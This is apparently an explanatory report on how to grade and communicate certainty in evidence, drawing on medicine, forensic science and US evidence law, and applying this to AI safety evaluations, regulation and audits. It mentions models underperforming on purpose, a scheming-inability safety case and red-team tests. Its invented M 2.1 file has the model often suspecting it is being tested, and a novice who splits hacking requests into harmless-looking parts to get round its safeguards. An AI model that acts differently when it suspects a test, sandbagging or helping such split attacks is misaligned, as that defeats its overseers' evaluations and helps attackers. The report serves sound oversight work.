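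van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, call these direct and indirect uncertainty and illustrate them with a coin. Someone who flips an ordinary coin can give heads a probability of 50% and be very confident in that figure. If the coin came from a suspected trickster, it might have two heads. The person might still say 50%, for want of anything better, but with little confidence.

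GRADE's ratings describe confidence in the evidence, so "low certainty" does not mean "unlikely". Readers can easily confuse the two, and experiments with health information suggest that they do.

### What a quality label changes

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, tested labels on 2,140 American adults in two randomised experiments. Every participant saw a graphic in which eye protection lowered the chance of catching or passing on covid-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions described the evidence as "low" quality and some as "high". The second experiment added a version with no label. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results in the second experiment:

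| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

People who saw the "low" label thought eye protection was less effective, although the percentages were the same. This shows that readers turn a statement about the evidence into a belief about the effect. Doing so may be reasonable, since someone who distrusts an estimate should rely more on what they believed before. The label reduced people's intention to wear eye protection in the first experiment but had no detectable effect on it in the second.

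Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled information as if it were high quality. Scores without a label were slightly lower than those with the "high" label, and although the difference was not significant, that does not prove the two are equal. But readers did not assume that unlabelled information was low quality, so a company that graded only its strong evidence would lose very little. A regulator who wants grades should therefore ask for one on every safety claim.

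The choice between "quality" and "certainty" made no detectable difference to trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions, though participants found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested whether readers understood statements about certainty. They gave 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians summaries of a trial of wearing glasses to prevent covid-19. The correct answer about the benefit was "mixed but more unsure than sure". In the United States, 21% chose it when the summary did not mention certainty, 33% when it used GRADE's wording and 37% when it used plainer language. In Norway, the figures were 42%, 42% and 53%.

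Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language helped modestly and that the effect of GRADE's wording was inconclusive. These results do not establish that plain language is better than GRADE's wording. The two differed by about 4 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Norway, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, chance could easily explain both differences.

Adding a margin of error to the plain version lowered the share of correct answers to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, because more people said they were "very unsure". The margin expresses only statistical uncertainty, but they seem to have taken it as a further sign that the evidence was poor. The test was strict in counting "very unsure" as wrong, but it suggests that printing a margin of error with a grade can make readers more doubtful than the evaluator intended.

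### When weak support counts against a claim

Some readers of forensic evidence take weak support for a claim as evidence against it, which is known as the weak evidence effect. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues gave students and online participants a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's testimony. The expert gave the strength of the evidence either as a likelihood ratio or in words from a standard scale. The first experiment had 494 participants and the second had 411.

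Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, gives an example from Martire's work in which an expert may testify that a mark is 4.5 times as likely if the suspect's shoe made it as if it did not. On the standard scale, this is "weak or limited" support. A juror who started at even odds that the shoe made the mark should then put the probability at about 82%. Mock jurors who saw the number became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. Those who saw the words became less inclined to think so, a reaction Perkins reports in over half of the participants.

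The jurors also responded similarly to ratios of 450 and 495,000. The difference hardly matters for someone who starts at even odds, since both ratios lead to near certainty. But if the starting odds are 1 to 100,000, a ratio of 450 raises the probability to only about 0.4%, while a ratio of 495,000 raises it to 83%.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the weak evidence effect. Martire and colleagues favour the explanation that jurors expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, so a weak item disappoints them. This makes some sense, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would presumably have used it. Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to “a study of the perception of verbal expressions”*, suggest instead that jurors confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of the claim, reading "weak support for guilt" as "guilt is improbable" and so as a reason to acquit.

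The effect also occurs outside courtrooms. *Perceiving Speaker’s Certainty* describes earlier experiments in which people forecast the results of public policies. People who received a weak piece of favourable evidence thought success was less likely than people who received no evidence did, even though those who judged the same evidence by itself considered it favourable.

### "Low certainty of harm"

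A regulator who reads "low certainty of harm" could take it to mean that harm is improbable, which is the mistake Berger and Stoel describe. The rater means that the evidence cannot settle whether the model causes harm. An untested model would get the lowest possible certainty for every kind of harm, so this misreading would make the least-tested model look the safest.

Readers can make the same mistake in reverse if the rater grades the opposite claim. "Low certainty that the model is safe" sounds alarming, even though it could describe the same file. In Martire's second experiment, however, the weak evidence effect appeared only when the evidence pointed towards guilt. A claim that a company's model is dangerous resembles an accusation, so weak evidence of danger may be especially likely to reassure people.

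### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed the research and found it limited, with some evidence that stating uncertainty need not harm an audience's reaction, though the effect varied with the person and the format. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments in which a numerical range had only very small effects on trust, but in their own work a "low quality" label lowered trust by about 0.4 points out of 7. In Holst's Norwegian trial, a margin of error also made the information seem less trustworthy when the summary included a statement about certainty.

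However, readers should trust weak evidence less. It would be a problem if they also stopped trusting the evaluator who was honest about the weakness, but Schneider mainly measured trust in the information itself.

Leaving out uncertainty also has risks. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. An official review later concluded that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction after the invasion.

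### Which practices have support

The participants in these experiments read mostly about climate, crime or infection, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation. The best-supported practice is to print the number beside the word every time. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that the research it reviewed unanimously criticised using words alone. Putting the number first may also help. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) cites an experiment in which people interpreted information more accurately when the number came before the word, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

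Evaluators can also narrow the printed range when the evidence justifies it. In the 2009 climate experiment, some participants saw ranges only 5 or 10 points wide. The ranges they gave in reply fell within the official limits 39% of the time, compared with 22% for participants who saw the full official ranges.

A table of definitions in an appendix is customary but helps readers little by itself. In the same experiment, access to such a table raised the share of readers' ranges that fell entirely within the official limits from 6% to only 14%.

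Verbal scales for the strength of evidence are mostly a matter of custom. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that forensic organisations use different scales without published studies to validate them. It cites a statistical convention that calls a ratio between 30 and 100 "very strong evidence". On a forensic scale in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a ratio of 50 is "moderate" and "very strong support" begins at 10,000. British forensic guidance, described in *Current state*, gives priority to the number and forbids readers to infer a ratio from a word.

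Nobody has established the best way to present likelihood ratios. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the papers do not answer the question. Eldridge describes a follow-up by Martire's team in which only the numerical format was resistant to the weak evidence effect, where readers mistake weak support for a claim for evidence against it. The formats covered different ranges, however, so the comparison was not quite fair. Eldridge also praises a proposal to state first which claim the evidence supports and then how strongly. This should make the mistake less likely, but neither Eldridge nor, in a later review, Morrison and colleagues knew of any test of the proposal.

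For the Active Site trial, an evaluator could replace "low certainty of material uplift" with wording such as: "We do not know whether AI materially helps novices in the laboratory. In a 2025 trial, novices with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.24 to 2.62 times, and the models have improved since." Officials might misread that too, but testing whether they do would be cheap. Holst and colleagues paid their American participants $4.30 each, about $3,100 for all 730.

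## What regulators and courts ask of evidence

American courts ask four separate questions about evidence. A judge cannot answer any of them from a certainty grade alone, and so cannot decide a case from one, even if she fully understands it.

### Relevance, admissibility, weight and proof

| Question | Test in an American civil trial | Who decides, if there is a jury |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence relevant? | It makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable | Judge |
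| May the jury hear it? | It satisfies the rules of admissibility, including those on reliability | Judge |
| How much weight does it deserve? | No fixed test | Jury |
| Has the claimant met the standard of proof? | Usually, the claim is more likely than not to be true, given all the evidence | Jury |

Likelihood ratios help to explain relevance, weight and the standard of proof. Evidence is relevant if its ratio differs from 1, so even a weak red team's clean result, with a ratio of 1.1, is relevant. Weight is roughly how far the ratio is from 1. The standard of proof applies to the odds after the jury has considered all the evidence. Admissibility fits the arithmetic less well, because a judge may exclude evidence of some value if the expert's method is unreliable.

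A rater could have high certainty that a model scores 90% on a chemistry exam, but the score would be irrelevant to a lawsuit about private data. A small trial that provides only low certainty may still be admissible if the expert describes it accurately. The grade is most useful for judging how much weight evidence deserves, but it covers only one body of evidence, and a jury may also consider internal emails and witness testimony.

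In a trial, the judge decides whether an expert's opinion is more likely than not to be reliable, and the jury later decides whether the claim is more likely than not to be true. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023), the judge's test is easier to pass because an opinion can be reliable enough to hear and still be wrong. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed writing the "more likely than not" standard into the general rule on admissibility. It also proposed a lower standard for relevance, requiring only that a jury could reasonably find that the evidence makes a fact more or less probable.

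### Why "more likely than not" is not moderate certainty

GRADE attaches no probability to "moderate certainty", though the phrase sounds like a probability a little above one half. A claim can have low certainty and still be more likely than not. For example, the Active Site trial gave only low certainty that mid-2025 models did not double novices' success in the laboratory. But someone who started at even odds between no effect and a doubling should be about 71% sure of no effect after seeing the results. If those were the only two possibilities in a civil case, 71% would meet the standard of proof.

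Conversely, high-certainty evidence can fall short in court. Suppose the victims of an attack sue an AI developer and have to prove that the attacker would have failed without the model. Suppose also that excellent trials establish with high certainty that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, Active Site's pooled estimate. For every 142 people who succeed with AI, 100 would have succeeded anyway. The probability that AI made the difference for any one of them is 42/142, or about 30%, so the victims would lose if they had no other evidence. In general, the probability is 1 − 1/R, where R is the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of success, so it exceeds 50% only when R is above 2. This assumes that AI never stops anyone who would otherwise have succeeded. Chat logs showing that the attacker was stuck until the model helped could easily change the answer.

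A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in 1995 to families who blamed a drug for birth defects. It required them to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a regulator's standard depends on the statute it is enforcing. A medical panel may strongly recommend against a treatment that could cause catastrophic harm, even on low-certainty evidence, but a regulator needs legal authority to act on evidence that uncertain.

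### How American courts screen experts

The birth defects case was *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* recounts that the families sued in 1984 over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and found an obstetrician willing to testify that it caused deformities. The trial court ruled against them under the older *Frye* test, which admitted only methods that scientists generally accepted.

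The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in 1993. It told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested five things to consider: whether the expert's theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges may consider other factors and don't have to apply all five.

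Rule 702 of the federal rules now governs expert testimony. A qualified expert may testify if the side calling them shows that it is more likely than not that

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the committee's reporter, explains that many courts had been letting juries hear experts who had too little data or had misapplied a method, on the theory that such defects affected only the weight of the testimony. The amendment rejects that theory. Some criticisms still affect only weight, such as the criticism that an expert with a sufficient basis has not read every study.

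The other change concerns exaggeration. The reporter had found forensic experts overstating their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and drafted an explicit ban. The Department of Justice opposed it, and some committee members feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely". The compromise was the present wording of the fourth requirement, which directs the judge to examine the opinion itself and exclude it if it goes further than the method can support.

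Judges exclude experts less often than this may suggest. The notes to the 2000 amendment describe exclusion as the exception and cross-examination as the usual way to challenge shaky testimony. State courts have their own rules, and some still use versions of *Frye*.

### A red-team report under Rule 702

Suppose attackers break into a hospital's computers with code they say a model wrote. The hospital sues the model's developer, which calls one of its red-teamers to testify that the safeguards were sound. The red-teamer's exercise was like Trajectory Labs' 74-hour test of Fable 5.1, which got no complete exploit from the model alone.

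| What the judge may consider | How it applies to the red-team exercise |
|---|---|
| Testing | Another team can repeat the attacks if the developer kept the logs and the same version of the model |
| Peer review | Probably none, which is not decisive |
| Error rate | Unknown, unless the team also attacked a model with a known weakness |
| Standards and controls | Weak, if nobody fixed the scoring rule beforehand |
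| General acceptance | Red-teaming is common, but a clean result has no agreed interpretation |
| Work done outside the lawsuit | Favours the developer, since the team did the work before release |

Whether the judge admits the testimony should depend heavily on what the red-teamer wants to say. "We obtained no complete exploit from this model alone in 74 hours" is a factual report that the logs support. "A team like ours would probably have found any serious weakness" is an opinion about how often such a team misses serious weaknesses. Nobody has measured that rate, so the judge would have good reason to exclude the opinion unless the witness could support it some other way. "The model could not have written this code" goes well beyond what the method can show, and the judge should exclude it. If the team had tested an earlier version or different filters, the witness would also have to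 explain why the results apply to the released product. The Supreme Court has upheld exclusion where there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

In cross-examination, the hospital's lawyer would ask about any sessions in which the testers succeeded with a second model's help, as Trajectory Labs did. The lawyer could also more easily present an expert who had reproduced the attack, because another expert could check the result.

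The developer usually could not give the jury the written report, because the hearsay rule limits the use of statements made outside court. Another safety expert could base an opinion on the report if experts in the field reasonably rely on such documents. Even then, the developer could show the jury the report only if its value in helping jurors evaluate that opinion substantially outweighed the risk of prejudice.

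### Evidence that an AI system produced

Many red teams use a language model to decide which replies are harmful. An expert who relies on those decisions has to defend them under Rule 702. The difficulty arises when a witness with no expertise, such as a technician who ran the software and printed the result, presents the output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no federal rule squarely prevents such testimony.

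A proposed Rule 707, which has not taken effect, would close the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, and public comment ran until February 2026. In June 2026, the committee above it declined to act and sent the draft back for further study. Trial lawyers had objected that "machine-generated" could cover surveillance footage and location data. Others feared poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The Department of Justice considered the problem speculative, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

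The May redraft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output reliably, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as an alternative to an expert, so a court might one day accept a good evaluation of the marking model instead.

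Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reports that the committee wanted time to digest a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. A lawyer can cite the draft rule as a sign of what the committee considers reliable, but not as law.

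### What judges know about error rates

Rule 702 works only if judges can evaluate methods. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports telephone interviews with a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only about 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether some possible result would prove a theory wrong) and about 4% of error rate. The judges did far better on peer review and general acceptance.

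Some judges may be able to recognize an untestable theory even if they cannot define falsifiability when phoned without warning. The survey is also 25 years old, and many of the judges surveyed worked in states that did not follow *Daubert*. But the sample was large enough that chance cannot explain figures this low.

Later research suggests that judges became stricter about expert testimony, but not necessarily better at statistics. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998 and found that judges in the later survey were more likely to examine expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. It also cites studies of published opinions in which judges still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014)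 notes earlier findings that judges have trouble understanding error rate and use it less often than the other factors.

A court that gives more weight to general acceptance than to error rates could favour a benchmark that every company uses, even if it measures the wrong thing, over a new test with a carefully measured miss rate. An expert can make the error rate easier for a judge to assess by stating how many of the models known to be dangerous the test missed and how many acceptable ones it flagged.

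### What AI laws require

The European Union sets the most demanding standards for the quality of evaluations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter calls for "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and does not come from flawed methods, which is similar to what GRADE raters check under risk of bias. It has external validity if it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test, which is similar to directness in GRADE.

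The Code also requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. A weak test harness would therefore be a compliance problem as well as a scientific one. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. But the Code does not set a level of certainty that the evidence must reach.

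American state laws concentrate on disclosure.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

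SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum quality for those assessments, so a company could comply by running a weak test and describing it accurately. Exaggerating would be legally riskier, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that writes "our tests show the model is safe" when its own staff rated the evidence as very low certainty might struggle to use that exception.

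*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check. Ziosi and colleagues think that California still needs a stronger evaluation system and that officials have yet to settle how detailed the frameworks should be.

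New York's law has a similar structure. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A reader of those audits should look first at what the auditor examined, because a company with a lax testing policy could pass an audit of whether it followed the policy.

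### Who bears the doubt

Policymakers often have to decide before good evidence exists. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, waiting for complete evidence may mean waiting until a technology is already in wide use, but acting early has its own risks. One risk, identified by Ziosi and colleagues, is that premature rules may entrench policies that don't work.

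One camp wants strong evidence before regulating. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill in 2024, he objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools offers some support for this caution. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

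Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence.

The burden of proof affects whether that evidence appears. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

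| Developer's choice and result | If the regulator must show that danger is more likely than not | If the developer must show a 95% probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Release (20% chance of danger) | No release (80% chance of safety) |
| Test finds nothing | Release (3% chance of danger) | Release (97% chance of safety) |
| Test flags the model | No release (69% chance of danger) | No release (31% chance of safety) |

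A demand for strong evidence before regulation can reward developers for not testing their models. When the regulator bears the burden of proof, the developer can release a model without testing it, so a test can only hurt the developer. Shifting the burden to the developer reverses this incentive, because a test can then only help.

Putting the burden on developers has drawbacks too. It gives them a reason to choose easy tests, so it needs quality requirements like those in the EU's Code. It could also keep harmless models off the market, because no practical number of prompts without a failure can rule out a very rare one. A sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for stricter rules. Weak evidence can justify a duty to test and report, since that duty does little damage if the risk turns out to be small, but a ban needs either better evidence or a much worse possible harm.

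### Independence and access

Much of the 2026 debate is about who should do the testing. CDT, a digital rights group, lists proposals that include having private organisations certify models, having a government body approve systems before release, and placing outside assessors inside AI companies. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), argues that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but that reliable evaluations remain hard for anyone to build. CDT also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

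Major companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. Evaluators often give up some independence to get access. Anthropic showed METR internal data under terms that let the company redact METR's report, while the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had only a public paper but could criticise it freely. A regulator with legal power to demand documents could give evaluators access without letting the company set the terms.

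People also move between the organisations involved, which makes independence harder to judge. *Trust but Verify* discloses that, since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually good evidence on what makes auditors honest. It describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully,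 and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Checkers can also remeasure a chimney's emissions far more easily than they can repeat a judgement about a model's intentions. But a state that requires AI audits could copy most of the design by collecting the fees itself, choosing the auditor, and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

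## Grading one mixed file of AI evidence

A regulator grading AI evidence will usually have a file whose items measure different things. The file below and all its numbers are invented. A developer has released a model, M 2.1, and claims, "As released, this model does not materially help a novice break into computer systems." The file contains five items.

- **Misuse prompts.** The developer sent M 2.1 500 requests for help with hacking, and it gave no harmful answer.
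- **Uplift trial.** Sixty novices had four hours to break into a practice network. Six of the 30 with the model succeeded, as did four of the 30 without it. The difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +25. The trial used a preview version of the model.
- **Behaviour test.** In 40 staged conversations, testers posed as novices planning an attack. The model never helped, but in 28 conversations its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.
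- **Incident reports.** Police recovered the chat logs of a novice who broke into a school's network. He had been stuck for two days until M 2.1 solved the problem, and he had split the work into harmless-looking requests. In a separate case, a security company suspects that an attacker used some version of M.
- **Outside review.** Reviewers used M 2.1 for two weeks, repeated 200 of the developer's prompts and found nothing that contradicted the claim. The developer did not let them read the trial's chat logs.

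### What has to change from medicine

The claim has to state the model version and its safeguards. Here "as released" means M 2.1 with its standard filters on, so results from the preview version are indirect evidence. Naik and colleagues apply a similar rule to AI agents. They give at most 1 point out of 3 for a safeguard that the software offers but that is not switched on in the release.

The rating also needs an expiry date. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that RAND's earlier study, apparently this trial, found no statistically significant uplift. But they also found that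 by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to non-experts, so a rating based only on the trial would have been out of date within months.

A rating may also need to lapse before its expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that such a case relies on a model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to add. It recommends stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, and a rating could include a similar statement.

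Raters should grade claims of harm and claims of safety separately, because a single incident can firmly establish that a model has helped somebody without showing how much it helps novices in general.

The starting level should depend on which rival explanations the study design can rule out. The trial is randomised, so it starts at high. A staged test can start at high for a claim about the model's own behaviour, but it should start at low for a claim about what novices achieve, because no novices take part. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to divide work among AI models, likewise starts its descriptive findings at high and its performance comparisons at low, partly because researchers in the reviewed studies chose their own baselines.

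Evidence that a developer withholds from reviewers should count against certainty. Srivastava and Sah argue that confidence is a property of the evidence available to the decision maker, not of the system. On that view, evidence that outsiders have not seen cannot raise their confidence. The closest category in Core GRADE is reporting bias. A developer with a good security reason for secrecy can avoid the deduction by letting a trusted reviewer read the material confidentially.

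### Marking the five items

The regulator has to define "materially" before anyone rates the file. Suppose it sets the threshold at 10 extra successes per 100 novices. The table gives one rater's marks for how well each item shows whether M 2.1 helps novices that much. A mark of −1 lowers the rating by one level.

| | Misuse prompts | Uplift trial | Behaviour test | Incident reports | Outside review |
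|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Low: no novices took part | High: chance decided who had the model | Low: testers only posed as novices | Low: no comparison group | Low: no novices took part |
| Risk of bias | 0: people checked every reply | 0: a break-in is easy to verify | −1: the model often suspected a test | 0: police recovered the full logs | 0: reviewers were unpaid and free to publish |
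| Inconsistency | 0: split requests explain the conflict with the school case | 0: the interval fits both help and no help | 0: split requests explain the conflict | 0: split requests explain the conflict | 0: split requests explain the conflict |
| Indirectness | −1: no split requests | −1: preview version | −1: no split requests | −1: one report names no version | −1: reviewers saw only a summary of the trial |
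| Imprecision | −1: up to 0.6% of such prompts could succeed | −2: interval from −12 to +25 | −1: only 12 conversations without suspicion | −1: only two cases | −1: only 200 prompts |
| Reporting bias | −1: developer has not listed its other tests | −1: developer withheld the chat logs | −1: developer has not listed its other tests | −1: the file includes only cases that someone noticed | 0: withheld logs already counted under the trial |
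| Level by itself | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The upper limit of 0.6% for the prompts comes from the rule of three. Even at that low rate, a novice who sent 100 independent requests would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In the behaviour test, the 12 conversations without signs of suspicion are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

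The clean tests seem to conflict with the school break-in, but a credible explanation is that the novice split up his requests and the testers did not. The rater therefore takes nothing off for inconsistency. But split requests are a realistic kind of attack that the tests left out, which is a reason to rate them down for indirectness.

All five items end at very low, so the final row is nearly useless. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, every comparison of performance also ended at low or very low. If a scale puts almost everything in its bottom two levels, a regulator needs the individual marks to tell a file with one fixable problem from a hopeless one.

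### Why the items cannot be added or multiplied

A hurried official who counts four reassuring items against one worrying one might wrongly decide in the developer's favour. Adding up the grades would be no better, because they are ranks, and two items graded very low do not amount to one graded low. Naik and colleagues similarly warn that their own evidence scores rank evidence by strength but are not probabilities.

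Multiplying likelihood ratios works for independent evidence, but much of this file is not independent. The reviewers reused the developer's prompts, so they could confirm how the model replied but not that the prompts were realistic. Suppose the same two employees wrote both the prompts and the staged conversations. Anything they overlooked, such as splitting up a request, would be missing from the prompts, the behaviour test and much of the review. The trial is less exposed to this problem because its participants could word their requests as they liked.

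Three clean results are weaker evidence if they share a blind spot than if they are independent. Suppose a model that gives no help always passes the prompts, the behaviour test and the review, and a model that materially helps novices passes each of them half the time. Each clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three results were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and an official who started at even odds would be 89% sure that the model gives no help.

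Now suppose that 40% of the models that help novices do so only when the user splits up the task, so they pass all three checks. The other 60% pass each check one time in six. A model that helps novices still passes any single check half the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6), so each clean result still has a ratio of 2. But it passes all three about 40% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³), so the combined ratio is only about 2.5, and the official should be about 71% sure. Adding more checks that miss the same 40% of models could never raise the ratio above 2.5.

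A rater can check for this kind of dependence by asking, for each pair of items, whether a single mistake could spoil both. In this file, the prompts, the behaviour test and the review should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### One rating without a pooled estimate

A rater cannot average results about replies to prompts with results about break-ins by novices. In *Rating the certainty in evidence in the absence of a single estimate*, Murad, Mustafa and colleagues explain how to use GRADE when studies cannot be pooled. Their example is five trials of programmes that teach people with chronic lung disease to manage their condition. The trials measured symptoms in different ways, including a breathlessness scale and patients' diaries.

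Raters judge each of the five reasons once across all the studies, considering each study's size and bias. For imprecision, a total of 400 participants or fewer is a warning sign. For inconsistency, raters compare the direction and size of the effects. Siedler's (2020) summary suggests asking whether the studies' results agree.

Murad and colleagues rated the evidence from five trials, with 623 patients, as low certainty. In the text, they give the reasons as risk of bias and inconsistency, but in the summary table they give risk of bias and imprecision. They explain in a note that they considered imprecision and inconsistency together, and they had marked imprecision as "borderline". The grade is the same either way, but anyone who wants better evidence needs to know whether to run larger trials or find out why the existing ones disagree.

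The guidance covers studies that estimate the effect of a treatment, so applying it to a file that includes police logs and an expert review extends it beyond its intended scope. Still, judging each reason for downgrading once for the whole file keeps the rater from counting the missing split requests three times. For M 2.1, the rater starts at high because the trial is the only item that measures what novices achieve. The rater then takes off one level for indirectness, two for imprecision (the trial had only 60 participants) and one for reporting bias. These deductions total four levels, but the rating can drop only three, so it ends at very low.

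The claim of harm, that M 2.1 has helped at least one novice break into a network, gets a separate rating. The school case directly supports this claim, so the evidence starts at high. It drops one level to moderate because only the police have examined the logs.

### What the regulator would see

> We rated M 2.1 with standard filters on 1 December 2026. This rating expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters. We do not know whether the model materially helps novices break into computer systems, meaning that at least 10 more novices in every 100 succeed. Our certainty that it does not help this much is very low, the lowest of four levels. This does not mean that the model is probably dangerous or that it is probably safe. In the only trial, 6 of 30 novices succeeded with the model and 4 of 30 succeeded without it. This result is compatible with anything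 from 12 fewer to 25 more successes per 100 novices. The model has helped at least one novice break into a real network. Our certainty about this is moderate, the second-highest level, because only the police have examined the records. The model gave no harmful answers to 500 test prompts and no help in 40 staged conversations. But it often identified these conversations as possible tests, and nobody tested requests that split an attack into harmless-looking parts, as the novice in the real case did. The developer has not shown the trial's chat logs to any outside reviewer. The most useful new evidence would be those logs, a test with split requests, and a trial of the released version with about 460 novices.

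A trial of 460 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 13.3% to 23.3%. That is nearly three times the number RAND recruited, so the regulator might ask for the logs and the new test first.

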